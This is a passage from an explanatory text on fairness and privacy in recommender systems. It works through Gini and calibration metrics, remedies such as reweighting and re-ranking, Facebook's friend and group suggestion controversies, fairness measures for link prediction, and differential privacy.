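Equal group averages can still hide inequality between individuals. The Gini index measures it by comparing every user with every other:

Gini = ΣΣ |*q(i)* − *q(j)*| / (2 × *n*² × average), summed over all pairs of users *i* and *j*, counting each pair in both orders

Suppose two women have recall scores of 0.5 and 0.1, and two men have 0.6 and 0. Both groups average 0.3, so the gap between them is zero. The differences between individuals, counting each pair twice, add up to 4.4, and the Gini index is 4.4 / (2 × 16 × 0.3), or about 0.46.

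In Rampisela and colleagues' tests, so many film viewers got no relevant recommendations that the inequality index between individuals was bound to be high. Their music data are a better test, because the language model that did best on films found at least one relevant artist for about two-thirds of the 16,611 listeners. The index was 0.16 between groups and 0.46 between individuals. The third of listeners who got no relevant artists would produce an index of 0.34 between individuals even if the model served everyone else equally well. Most of the inequality between individuals is therefore still between these listeners and the rest. Two collaborative-filtering methods gave similar results, so the pattern is not limited to language models.

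As Rampisela and colleagues divided people into finer groups by combining more traits, such as age, gender and country, the measured inequality between groups generally rose. But the inequality within groups stayed almost as high as the inequality between individuals overall. A service could therefore publish accuracy figures for dozens of groups and still miss most of the people it serves badly.

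Even a low index for groups needs careful interpretation. For films, the index was only 0.13, but the average NDCG scores of the twelve groups spanned a range of 0.188, which is large compared with the average of 0.231 over all users. The gap may be less serious than it looks, because the smallest group had two members and an average over two people is unreliable.

### Keeping the proportions of a person's interests

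An accurate recommender can also be unfair to one of a reader's interests. Suppose 70% of a reader's clicks are on politics and 30% on sport, and the system estimates a 7% chance that the reader will click each new politics story and a 3% chance for each sports story. Ranking by those estimates fills all ten places in the list with politics and leaves out sport.

Calibration is the requirement that a list keep the proportions of the user's interests. A common way to measure departures from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

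distance = Σ *p(c)* × ln(*p(c)* / *q(c)*), summed over categories *c*

Here *p(c)* is a category's share of the user's history and *q(c)* is its share of the list. If the history is 70% politics and 30% sport, a list of seven politics stories and three sports stories has a distance of 0. With nine and one, the distance is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. If the list contains no sport, the formula divides by zero, so researchers usually mix a small amount of the history into *q*. To calibrate a list, a program can fill it one place at a time, each time choosing the item that best balances high predicted interest with a small distance.

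Calibration can use levels of popularity as its categories instead of topics. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes how Abdollahpouri used this method to re-rank films for people who like unpopular ones. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) compares the popularity of the music Last.fm users played with that of the music recommenders suggested, and reports that most recommenders intensified the popularity bias of female users. Recommenders that amplified the bias less did not necessarily have lower NDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, so better calibration need not reduce accuracy.

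Calibration is practical because a service can check it for each user without knowing anyone's gender or age. But a list can have the right proportion of sports stories even when the stories themselves are bad. Calibration can also tie people to their past choices, including those that earlier recommendations led them to make.

Calibration also conflicts with another definition of fairness, recommendation independence, which requires that the chance of recommending an item not depend on the user's gender or other protected trait. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) gives MovieLens figures in which the average woman had rated 55 romances and 52 action films, and the average man had rated 37 romances and 83 action films. Calibrated lists would contain more action films for men than for women, which independence would forbid, so a service cannot fully satisfy both definitions.

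In an experiment with 800 people, *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* found that women, the majority group in the experiment, rated gender-biased recommendations significantly higher than de-biased ones, while men had no preference. Teaching participants about gender bias raised their acceptance of de-biasing, but not significantly. The biased recommendations may have been closer to what the women wanted, but that wouldn't necessarily make them good to offer, since people's preferences can reflect the same stereotypes as the data.

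### Reweighting, fairness terms and re-ranking

A developer who finds a gap can intervene before, during or after training. The 2023 survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* describes a wide variety of methods, which also use different definitions of unfairness.

Reweighting changes how much each person's records count during training. With 900 majority users and 100 minority users who have equally long histories, the program can multiply every minority user's errors by nine. Both groups then count equally in the total error, so the recommender can no longer do well by serving only the majority. Unlike the resampling that Ekstrand and colleagues used, reweighting keeps all the data. But it cannot add information, and when there are very few minority users, it may fit the recommender to their individual quirks.

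A fairness term leaves the data alone and changes what the training tries to minimise:

total = prediction error + β × unfairness

Suppose one version of a recommender has an error of 0.80 and an unfairness of 0.10, and another has 0.82 and 0.04. If β is 0.1, the totals are 0.810 and 0.824, so training favours the first. If β is 0.5, they are 0.85 and 0.84, so it favours the second. In choosing β, the developer decides how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

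Yao and Huang tried several definitions of unfairness. One of them, value unfairness, compares how far predictions are too high or too low for each group. If the system predicts a film's rating 0.4 stars too low for women and 0.2 too high for men, the unfairness for that film is 0.6, and the measure averages this over all films. On MovieLens data, adding each measure to the training objective gave the best results on that measure, with no significant change in prediction error. However, the researchers had selected five film genres with a noticeable gender effect, so the test favoured methods that correct such effects.

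Re-ranking changes recommendations after a recommender has produced them. In the version by Li and colleagues that Boratto and colleagues tested, the ordinary recommender first lists candidates for each user. A second program then picks the final list from these candidates, keeping total predicted quality as high as it can while limiting the gap between groups. It needs an estimate of how good each list is for each user, which can come from interactions the developer held back.

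The service with recall of 0.30 for 900 majority users and 0.18 for 100 minority users has a gap of 0.12. If the limit is set at 0.05, the program has to change the lists. The top of the minority users' lists is full of majority favourites, and some items the minority would like are further down. Moving these up raises the minority's recall to 0.24, which is the best the program can do with the candidates it has. The gap is still 0.06, so the program also has to give the majority slightly worse lists, with a recall of 0.29. This brings the gap down to 0.05 and lowers the overall average from 0.288 to (900 × 0.29 + 100 × 0.24) / 1,000, or 0.285.

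### The remedies on the same data

Researchers who propose a remedy usually compare it with doing nothing, using data and measures they chose themselves. Boratto and colleagues collected 15 published remedies, got eight of them working, and tested those on the same two datasets. The table shows some of their results for gender. The gap is positive when the larger group did better and negative when the smaller group did.

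| Remedy and recommender | Data | NDCG: before → after | Gap: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, neighbour method | Films | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 |
| Resampling, neighbour method | Music | 0.287 → 0.286 | −0.127 → −0.116 |
| Resampling, most popular items | Music | 0.312 → 0.321 | −0.085 → −0.102 |
| Fairness term, balanced neighbours | Films | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 |
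| Fairness term, balanced neighbours | Music | 0.348 → 0.301 | −0.128 → 0.072 |
| Re-ranking, matrix factorisation | Films | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 |
| Re-ranking, matrix factorisation | Music | 0.163 → 0.164 | −0.069 → −0.049 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are for the worse. The fairness term in the table steers the recommender towards using equal numbers of women and men as similar users. It widened the gap for films, and for music it shifted the advantage from the smaller group to the larger one. Re-ranking did best in this comparison, with almost no loss of accuracy. But when Boratto and colleagues divided the music listeners by age instead of gender, re-ranking widened the gap for all four recommenders they tried it on. With only 268 listeners, a limit that holds on one part of the data can easily fail on another.

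Reducing one kind of unfairness may worsen another. On the film data, a fairness term designed for independence from gender made the predicted ratings for women and men more alike, but the gap between the two groups' typical errors grew from 0.029 to 0.046 stars.

Two other remedies produced large improvements on the music data, though much of the gain probably came from repairing a poor model. One added fake users to the training data, with ratings chosen to make the results fairer for real users. It cut the typical error from 1.49 to 1.19 and the gender gap in error from 0.145 to 0.029. The other filtered information about sensitive traits out of the embeddings, with similar results. These remedies started from the two worst recommenders in the comparison, while the others had errors of 1.26 or less without any treatment. On the film data, where the same two recommenders worked normally,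 the gender gap barely changed.

### Equal scores through worse service

Some of the gaps in the data-minimisation tests narrowed through levelling down, which can also happen when a service sets out to be fair. The service with 1,000 users could meet its 0.05 limit on the gap between groups by leaving the minority at 0.18 and cutting the majority to 0.23. The average would drop to 0.225 without any gain for either group.

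*Fairness in Information Access Systems* objects to this, arguing that good recommendations are not in limited supply. When a bank has a limited amount to lend, approving one applicant can mean refusing another, but giving a man good film recommendations doesn't usually make a woman's worse. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, describe the inequality as a symptom of the actual problem, which is that the system fails to give some users good recommendations. They warn that training a system to minimise the gap can needlessly put users in competition with each other.

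Boratto and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. Their averages and gaps, together with the 72% share of men, allow a rough estimate of each gender's NDCG. When they applied resampling to the neighbour method for films, men's NDCG fell from about 0.151 to 0.142 while women's stayed at about 0.11, so the gap narrowed only because men's recommendations got worse. Re-ranking did better, raising women's NDCG from about 0.109 to 0.112 and lowering men's from about 0.129 to 0.127.

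A reasonable reply to the objection is that one set of embeddings has to serve everybody during training, so an adjustment that helps one group can hurt another, even though the finished lists don't compete with each other. A real gain for the minority may therefore require some loss for the majority. In the invented example, 900 people lose 0.01 each and 100 people gain 0.06 each. The total falls, but many people would still accept the exchange because those who gain had the worst service.

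In the example, the majority's loss was unnecessary. The minority gained because better items moved up its own lists, while the majority lost only because of the limit on the gap. If the service had left the majority at 0.30, the gap would have been 0.06 and the average would have risen to 0.294, higher than before the remedy. It is hard to see what users gained from narrowing the gap by the last hundredth. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum quality for every group, or by giving the worst-served group more weight, instead of penalising the gap. Publishing each group's score next to the gap would also make levelling down easy to spot, and the same precaution makes sense for housing and job adverts.

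The better remedy is often outside the algorithm. Ekstrand and Pera give the example of a music service that performs badly in one region because it has poor data about songs from there. Better data would help those listeners without disadvantaging anyone else. Children are another case, since adults produce most of the records on sites such as Goodreads and Amazon. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) raises the concern that research on recommenders has also mostly studied mainstream users. Ekstrand and Pera list alternatives that include separate services such as Spotify Kids and an experimental television interface that suggested programmes about trucks when a child held up a toy truck. Improving the accuracy score for children in the ordinary interface might not have met their needs.

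### What hidden histories leave out

All of these film and music gaps were measured on recorded histories, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. If a site has shown women mostly popular films, a recommender that repeats them will outscore one that finds obscure films women would love. This bias in the test, more than listeners' preferences, may explain why recommending the most popular artists achieved an NDCG of 0.312 on the Last.fm data, while three methods that personalised their lists with embeddings scored between 0.163 and 0.246.

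The records also leave out people who gave up. If women who got bad recommendations stopped using a site, the women who remain will be those it suits, and the measured gap will be too small. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* raises this problem and that of uneven exposure. Ekstrand and colleagues found that demographic differences interact with popularity bias in a complex and probably harmful way.

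Comparing groups' scores on these tests is fair only if the tests' flaws affect all groups equally. A group with unusual tastes has probably seen less of what it would like, so its score loses more credit for good suggestions. It is better to correct the scores. *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017) acknowledges that recorded ratings may not reflect people's true preferences, and suggests modelling the chance that someone rates an item separately from the rating they give. If a woman had only a one-in-five chance of coming across a film, for instance, a correct recommendation of it could count five times. The correction is only as good as the estimate of that chance, and it can't help with films that nobody in her position ever saw.

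A service can also test recommendations on live users and compare the groups' clicks, using the same formula for the gap. This avoids relying on old histories, and Boratto and colleagues call for such tests to check whether fairness gains in recorded data hold in real use. But two equally satisfied groups may behave differently, which *Fairness in Information Access Systems* calls a failure of measurement invariance. If older readers open one article and read it to the end while younger readers open five and skim them, a service that counts clicks will conclude that it serves older readers worse.

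## Suggested friends and groups: exposed ties and overlooked minorities

A friend suggestion, unlike a film recommendation, affects the person it names as well as the person who receives it. The person named may not want the recipient to find them. Social platforms produce these suggestions by looking for pairs of people who probably know each other but have not connected on the site, a method called link prediction.

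### Predicting a missing tie

The simplest method counts shared contacts. Suppose six people use the neighbourhood site. Amina knows Ben and Dev, who also know each other. Ben and Dev both know Elif, Elif knows Carla, and Carla knows Finn. Eight pairs don't know each other, and four of those pairs share at least one contact.

| Pair | Shared contacts | Jaccard score | Adamic–Adar score |
|---|---|---|---|
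| Amina and Elif | 2 (Ben, Dev) | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| Elif and Finn | 1 (Carla) | 0.33 | 1.44 |
| Ben and Carla | 1 (Elif) | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Dev and Carla | 1 (Elif) | 0.25 | 0.91 |

The Jaccard score for two people is the number of contacts they share divided by the number of people at least one of them knows. The Adamic–Adar score adds up 1/ln(*n*) over the shared contacts, where *n* is the number of people each contact knows, so contacts who know fewer people add more to the score. Elif and Finn, linked by Carla, therefore score higher than Ben and Carla, linked by Elif, because Carla knows fewer people than Elif.

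Facebook launched "People You May Know" in 2008, two years after the professional network LinkedIn started a feature with the same name. According to *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a December 2024 description by Facebook's owner, Meta, the software first collects candidates such as friends of friends and members of the same groups. It then ranks them by how likely the user is to send a request and how likely the other person is to accept it. One signal is mutual friends as a share of total friends, which is similar to the Jaccard score. Another is whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details.

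In a 2010 talk described in Gizmodo Australia's history of the feature, the Facebook engineer Lars Backstrom explained that a cluster of recent friendships suggests a new circle has formed offline. A 2014 Facebook patent application proposed finding offline ties by detecting when two phones were in the same place and using their motion sensors to tell whether the owners were walking together. Facebook said it had not put this into practice.

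### Other people's address books

Now suppose that Elif is a psychiatrist, that Ben, Dev and Carla are her patients, and that the ties are phone numbers in address books. Elif is the only link between Ben and Carla. If the site suggests Carla to Ben, it gives him a strong hint that she is a patient too.

The Adamic–Adar score would reduce this risk if the site knew how many people Elif deals with, because a shared contact with 200 ties adds only 0.19 to the score. But a psychiatrist who rarely uses the site, and whose number is in only a few uploaded address books, appears to have few ties, so the score gives a link through her a lot of weight.

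This can happen without Elif uploading anything. If Ben and Carla each let the site read their phone contacts, it finds her number in both. Gizmodo Australia reports that Facebook attached numbers and email addresses found this way to people's accounts as "shadow" contact information, which those people could not see. Kashmir Hill, who wrote that report, later tested part of the claim. *Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information* (Hill, 2018) describes how she aimed an advert at the office landline of Alan Mislove, a computer scientist who had never given Facebook that number, and he saw it within hours. The test shows that Facebook had connected the number to his account and let advertisers use it, but not that it used the number to suggest friends.

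Consent works badly here because a person's privacy depends on everyone who has their number. Suppose 100 people have Elif's number and each has a 5% chance of uploading an address book. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even if Elif refuses every request for her own contacts, the site will almost certainly get her number.

In PBS NewsHour's *How Facebook uses a hidden feature to share your information with advertisers*, Hill said that Facebook would not show people this information because the company regarded it as belonging to whoever had uploaded it. Hill thought Europeans had a strong legal claim to see it. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the wrong better than ownership does. Patients have a psychiatrist's number so that they can call her, and using it to suggest them to each other as friends breaks the norm under which she gave it out.

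Even the people who uploaded contacts did not always know what they had agreed to. In 2009, users noticed Facebook suggesting people they had emailed years before. The company had kept the addresses from a sign-up tool for finding friends and, according to Canada's privacy commissioner, disclosed this only after an investigation in 2012.

### What "People You May Know" exposed

Hill investigated Facebook's friend suggestions from 2016 to 2018. Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016) describes the best-known case. A small-town psychiatrist, called Lisa in the article, noticed that Facebook was suggesting her patients to her as friends. Then a patient in his thirties, a snowboarder, showed her his own list. It usually contained people his age, but now it included older and infirm people, some of whom Lisa recognised as her patients. Another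 patient learned the full name of someone she had seen in the office lift when Facebook suggested that person as a friend. Lisa's patients included people with HIV and women in violent relationships.

The cause is much less certain. Lisa had not shared her contacts or befriended any patients. She suspected that Facebook had detected that she and the patients were in the same place, but the company said it had used location only in a brief, city-level test. Hill then learned that Lisa had given Facebook her mobile number, and guessed that the patients had it in their phones. Hill could not speak to the patients for privacy reasons, so nobody checked whether they had uploaded their contacts. Facebook said it had too little information to explain the suggestions.

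Coincidence is a possible explanation, since the lists are long. In Gizmodo's *Facebook Figured Out My Family Secrets, And It Won't Tell Me How*, Hill recorded more than 1,400 different suggestions over one summer and knew only about 200 of the people. In a small town, a list that long would probably include a few patients, some through ordinary mutual friends. But coincidence doesn't easily explain why a young snowboarder's list suddenly included several elderly patients of the same psychiatrist. The phone-number theory is plausible, though Hill's 2018 history states it more firmly than the original article did.

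One of the 1,400 was Rebecca Porter, a great-aunt by marriage whom Hill had never heard of. They had no Facebook friends in common, and none of the relatives who connected them used the site. Porter confirmed the relationship. Facebook refused to say how it had found her, citing privacy, and denied using information from data brokers. Hill later worked out a possible route through her stepmother, who was her Facebook friend. The stepmother and Porter both had contact details for another member of the Porter family.

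If that is right, Facebook was making a kind of suggestion that its own engineers had once avoided. A person familiar with the feature's early development told Hill that the team avoided suggesting two people to each other only because both were in a third person's private address book, since a man may have both his wife's and his mistress's numbers. Facebook also said that the feature used more than 100 signals and that no single one could trigger a suggestion. That doesn't rule out either of Hill's theories, because Facebook could have combined a shared phone number with a signal as weak as living in the same town.

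The consequences were potentially worse for a sex worker who appears in Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* under the name Leila. She used a separate name, email address and phone for work, and had given Facebook none of them, but Facebook still suggested some of her regular clients to her. She feared that it was also showing these clients her account, which was under her real name, but the article does not establish this. Ela Darling, who worked in pornography, said that Facebook suggested her private account to fans, some of whom harassed her and tried to find her family. The cause is unknown in both cases. Leila suspected location data or other apps on her phone, and Facebook denied using either.

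### Facebook's explanations and the current settings

Facebook's denials are hard to assess because its account of how it suggests friends kept changing. Gizmodo Australia (2017) reports that in 2016 a spokesperson told Hill that location was one of the factors behind the suggestions. After Hill published this, another spokesperson said that Facebook was not using location and had only tested it once. Gizmodo's *How Facebook Schemed Against Its Users* reports that the company also told Hill it had tested whether logs of calls and texts improved suggestions but had not launched the idea. Tests can still expose people, because a company's denial that it uses some kind of data may be true of the finished product while some users are getting suggestions based on that data.

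Hill also asked whether users could opt out. Facebook replied that it did not think people would find this useful, but said anyone who blocked all friend requests would disappear from other people's suggestions. It withdrew that advice after publication. Most users could not choose that setting, and choosing it did not remove people from suggestions. Facebook admitted that it "fell short" in Leila's case.

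It also agreed to stop suggesting people to users who could not send them a request. According to Meta's current description, someone who accepts requests only from friends of friends will now appear only in the suggestions of friends of friends. This would probably have helped Lisa's patients, at least those with no mutual friends. It would not have helped Kevin Kantor, a poet whose rapist appeared among his suggestions in 2015, because the two had three friends in common. Users can also hide the suggestions or dismiss a name, but they can still appear in other people's suggestions, and Meta lists no setting that completely prevents this.

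Users would lose little from a full opt-out, since they could still search for each other by name. Meta would lose more. Backstrom said in 2010 that the feature accounted for "a significant chunk" of new Facebook friendships, and that people with more friends used the site more. Some of those friendships must have been welcome, and Hill enjoyed talking to Porter. But this only justifies keeping the feature for people who want it, not including everyone else.

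### Health groups and political groups

Group suggestions rely on similar evidence. Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, dated March 2025, describes software that collects groups the user's friends have joined and groups on topics the user has recently engaged with. It removes groups that break Facebook's rules, are in the wrong place or language, or have few members. It then scores the rest partly on their size, how often people join, and how similar their members are to the user. This is collaborative filtering applied to communities, and it favours large groups much as a film recommender favours popular films.

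In September 2020, Facebook stopped suggesting health groups, though users could still search for them and invite friends to join. Alison (2020), in *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*, explained that these groups could offer support in difficult circumstances, but that people needed to get health information from authoritative sources. Under its *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020), Facebook likewise allows some content on the site without promoting it.

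Facebook then removed civic and political groups and newly created groups from its suggestions in the United States. In March 2021 it began extending this worldwide. In *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*, Alison (2021) justified the policy by saying that the company has a greater responsibility for what it recommends than for what it merely hosts. He also acknowledged that it disadvantaged people running good groups on similar topics.

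Facebook did not apply either rule consistently. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* used a panel of more than 1,900 people who shared what Facebook showed them. Of the 100 groups Facebook suggested most often to the panel in December 2020, 12 were political, although Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress in October that such suggestions had stopped. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Recommending Anti-Vaccine Groups. It Didn't* (2021) reported that Facebook had suggested a group called "Covid-19 is a HOAX" to one panel member.

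Meta has since reversed the political rule. In January 2025, its *Approach to political content* said that Meta might recommend political posts from accounts that users did not follow, but did not mention groups. The version dated September 2025, *Our Approach to Political Content*, adds "Groups You Should Join" to the places where political content may appear. Users can adjust how much of it they see. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that it had "proven impractical" to draw a line around politics on those two services.

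It is less clear whether Meta still excludes all health groups from its suggestions. An undated version of the guidelines on Facebook excludes groups that repeatedly share exaggerated health claims or debunked claims about vaccines, but doesn't exclude health groups as a category. Meta's 2025 description of group suggestions doesn't mention such a ban either. Meta may have dropped the 2020 rule or may apply it without listing it.

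A ban on suggestions is a larger loss for people with rare illnesses than for people with common ones, who lose little because they can search for a group by name. If an illness affects one person in 20,000, the chance that at least one of a user's 300 friends has it is about 1.5%, so an invitation from a fellow patient is unlikely. People without a diagnosis also can't search by name, because they don't know what their illness is called. *How Do We Help Keep Private Groups Safe?* (Alison, 2019) gives rare health conditions and LGBTQ identity as examples of what private groups are good for. A tenants' campaign or a small political cause has a similar problem if potential members don't know it exists.

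Even suggesting a health group can expose someone. If a site suggests an HIV support group, anyone who sees the screen may draw a conclusion about its owner, rightly or wrongly. Joining the group exposes more. In a 2019 letter from Congress, described by The Verge Today, lawmakers asked Facebook whether insurers and bullies might have obtained personal health information from closed groups. The company replied that it makes clear to people that other members can see they have joined. That is reasonable for a local running club, but people seeking help with an illness may not think about who else is in the group.

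Facebook justified its health rule by the need for accurate information, and a narrower rule against misleading groups serves that purpose with less harm to patients. But it takes finer judgement to enforce, and Facebook struggled to enforce even the simpler ban. The privacy problem needs a different remedy, such as suggesting health groups only to people who have asked for them. This would help patients who know what to ask for, without the site having to guess who is ill, but it would do little for people who don't yet know that they need such a group.

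### When suggestions make a minority less visible

Friend suggestions can also harm people by leaving them out. Each accepted suggestion adds a tie to the network, and the software bases its next suggestions on the updated network. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated this process to see how it affects a minority.

Ferrara and colleagues built artificial networks, each with 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority, and about 30,000 one-way follows like those on Twitter. Homophily is a preference for connecting with one's own group, and heterophily is a preference for the other group. The model sets this preference with a number from 0 to 1. At 0.8, a person gives members of their own group a weight of 0.8 and everyone else 0.2, while at 0.5 group membership makes no difference. The chance of following someone is proportional to this weight multiplied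 by the number of followers that person already has. The researchers varied the preference separately for the two groups and built four networks for each of 121 combinations.

They applied five algorithms, none of which used group membership:

- Two-hops suggests people whom the user's contacts follow, and counts the paths.
- Personalised PageRank follows links at random, repeatedly starting again from the user, and suggests the person it reaches most often.
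- Who-to-Follow, from Twitter, uses a similar walk to find a circle around the user, then suggests people whom that circle follows.
- Common-followed suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user.
- Node2Vec gives each person an embedding based on their surroundings in the network and suggests the person with the most similar one.

In each of 30 rounds, everyone followed the top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. Ferrara and colleagues measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 100 people by PageRank, a score that is higher for people whose followers also score highly. A share of 30% would match the minority's share of the population.

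When both groups were heterophilic, the minority lost visibility under all five algorithms. When only one group was homophilic, Two-hops, Personalised PageRank and Who-to-Follow had little effect, because most links already pointed to that group. When both groups had a homophily of 0.8, these three algorithms strengthened links to the majority, and the minority became less visible. But they could make the minority more visible if it was the more homophilic group, for example at 0.9 against the majority's 0.7.

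Of the other two algorithms, Common-followed had the largest effects in both directions, and sharply reduced the minority's visibility when only the minority was homophilic. Node2Vec had smaller and more balanced effects. When both groups were homophilic, these two algorithms could make larger minorities more visible, but they also added links within the minority, which Ferrara and colleagues warn leads to segregation.

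The loss in heterophilic networks occurred even though Two-hops and the two algorithms based on random walks also increased the links between minority members. A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. If each group's preference is 0.2 and everyone is equally popular and active, about 63% of the majority's follows go to the minority, and 90% of the minority's go to the majority. Two steps along these links usually lead back to the starting group. Among minority members, the share of links that stay inside the group rises from 10% for direct follows to 58% for two-step paths. But the majority is larger and also links more to its own members, so the share of all links that point to the minority falls from 47% to 38%.

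In this calculation the minority still gets more than its 30% share. In the simulated networks, too, it mostly started out over-represented when the majority was heterophilic, so at least part of its loss brought it closer to parity. With a preference of 0.8 in both groups, the same calculation gives a fall from 26% to 23%. This loss is smaller, but it affects a minority that already had less than its share. *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022), a survey of fairness in social networks, reports that people generally prefer their own group, so this case is also the more realistic one.

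Ferrara and colleagues did not validate the simulation on real data. They also assumed that people accept every top suggestion and that all five algorithms make equally relevant suggestions. In the simulation, every algorithm except Node2Vec made the distribution of followers more unequal. This finding does have some outside support, because an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's suggestions benefited its most popular users far more than the average user.

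They call Node2Vec a promising alternative for this reason. That may be too generous, because Saxena and colleagues describe another study that found a strong bias between groups in Node2Vec's recommendations. An algorithm can spread followers more evenly among individuals and still favour one group.

### Measuring fairness between pairs of groups

Friend suggestions can miss ties between groups partly because people in different groups tend to have fewer contacts in common, even when they are friends. Saxena and colleagues took the friendships of 26 Dutch pupils, hid about a tenth of them and scored the missing pairs by the Jaccard and Adamic–Adar methods. Hidden friendships between a boy and a girl scored lower than those between pupils of the same gender. An earlier test by Saxena with nine scoring methods on many real networks found the same pattern for links between communities.

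The six-person network has this problem if Carla and Finn are the minority. Amina and Elif are the only majority pair without a tie, and they share two contacts. None of the seven cross-group pairs shares more than one contact, so if the site suggests only pairs with at least two, it suggests no one across the groups. One remedy is a lower threshold for cross-group pairs. With a threshold of one, the site would also suggest Elif to Finn, and Carla to both Ben and Dev. In Saxena's tests, separate thresholds greatly improved the accuracy of predicted links between communities.

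Whether the result is fair depends on the measure. Statistical parity compares the proportion of possible pairs that the site suggests in each combination of groups:

rate for groups *i* and *j* = suggested pairs / possible pairs

With the lower threshold, the rate is 1 out of 1 for majority pairs and 3 out of 7 for cross-group pairs, so cross-group pairs appear to do worse. Equality of recommendation at group level compares the number of suggestions instead, and by that measure cross-group pairs do better, with three suggestions to one. Accuracy parity compares how often the site is right about each combination, including pairs it correctly leaves out. When there are more than two combinations, researchers usually report the variance between them.

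A fourth measure requires every group to make up the same average share of users' suggestion lists. With two groups, half the suggestions must come from each, whatever their sizes. Suppose a site adopts this as its definition of fairness, a minority makes up 10% of its users, and everyone gets ten suggestions. The average minority member would then appear on 50 lists, nine times as many as the average majority member, who would appear on about 5.6.

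Many researchers use a coarser version of statistical parity, which only compares the suggestion rate for same-group pairs with the rate for cross-group pairs. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) shows that this can hide unequal treatment of majority pairs and minority pairs. Suppose a site has ten majority users, six minority users and no ties yet. There are 60 same-group pairs (45 majority and 15 minority) and 60 cross-group pairs. If the site suggests 12 majority pairs, 12 cross-group pairs and no minority pairs, both rates are 20% and the measured gap is zero. The paper also found that the top 100 suggestions of several existing methods over-represented some kinds of pair even though their gap was low.

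The measure also ignores order. In the paper, the fairest and least fair orderings of the same mix of pairs had identical gaps. Order matters because pairs near the top get disproportionately more attention, as *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) points out in its attempt to reproduce the earlier paper's claims. A better measure compares the mix with a target at each position and gives the top positions more weight.

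Some combinations of groups contain very few pairs. In the six-person network, one suggestion moves the majority's rate from 0% to 100%. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues for statistical tests that account for group size, because a fixed threshold can flag noise in a small group and miss a real difference in a large one. All these measures also need group labels, which Saxena and colleagues note are often missing from social networks.

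### Visibility that a minority may not want

The fairness measures treat being suggested as a benefit. That is often right on a professional network, where someone who is overlooked can miss out on a job. But a fairer share of exposure could seriously harm people like Leila and Darling, who took care to keep one identity hidden from people who knew the other, or a gay teenager who wants to meet other gay people without being suggested to classmates.

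This objection is strong against any rule that raises a whole group's exposure without asking its members, but much weaker against giving minority members better suggestions. The formulas that Saxena and colleagues describe can distinguish the two, because they count suggestions of women to men separately from suggestions of men to women. A platform could therefore try to give every group equally useful suggestions while letting each person decide who may see them as a suggestion. The separation is imperfect, since a user who accepts a suggestion and sends a request becomes visible to the other person.

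A platform could also calculate exposure only among people who have chosen to appear in suggestions. This respects their choice but can make an unsafe platform look fair. If harassment leads half of a minority to hide, the remaining half may still get its proportional share of exposure. The platform would also need to report how many people in each group opt out, and ask some of them why.

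## Adding noise to protect users: who loses accuracy

A service can protect all its users, not only those who think to opt out of suggestions, by adding random noise to their records or to the calculations that train the recommender. Unlike keeping less data, adding noise can come with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. But it also makes recommendations less accurate, and some users lose much more accuracy than others.

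### What differential privacy promises

Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe the idea as a promise that people will not be affected by letting others use their data in a study, whatever other information is available. Taken literally, the promise would make data useless, because an output that nobody's data can affect tells us nothing. The mathematical definition therefore allows a small effect and limits its size. An algorithm *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set of outputs *S*,

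Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Suppose the neighbourhood site would have a 10% chance of suggesting the choir to Ben if Amina had never joined it. With an epsilon of 0.1, her joining can raise that chance to 11% at most. With an epsilon of 1, the limit is 27%. With an epsilon of 5, the limit is 148 times the original chance, which is above 100% here and so rules out nothing. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, a guide to the method, says that theorists often recommend an epsilon of about 1. Epsilon is called a budget because privacy losses add up, so two releases of the same data at epsilon 1 can have a combined epsilon of 2.

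The limit holds no matter what else an attacker knows. If Netflix had released its data through a differentially private algorithm, someone who knew a subscriber's public film ratings could have learned little more from the release than if that subscriber's data had been left out.

But the guarantee doesn't cover conclusions about people in general. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance costs rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They don't count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. In the same way, a company that has learned from other users which films women tend to watch can still guess Amina's gender from her own viewing.

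The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one record. The recommender studies discussed here mostly protect single likes or ratings, not a person's whole history. If each of a person's 50 likes has an epsilon of 1, the limit for the whole history is e⁵⁰, which is too high to give any practical protection.

### Noise in the records

Randomised response is the simplest way to get such a guarantee. It began in the mid-twentieth century as a survey method for embarrassing questions. Each respondent secretly uses a spinner to determine whether to answer truthfully or lie. Nobody else can be sure whether a given answer is true, but the researcher knows how often to expect lies and can correct the totals.

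A recommender can do the same with likes, keeping each true like with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and turning each blank into a false like with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

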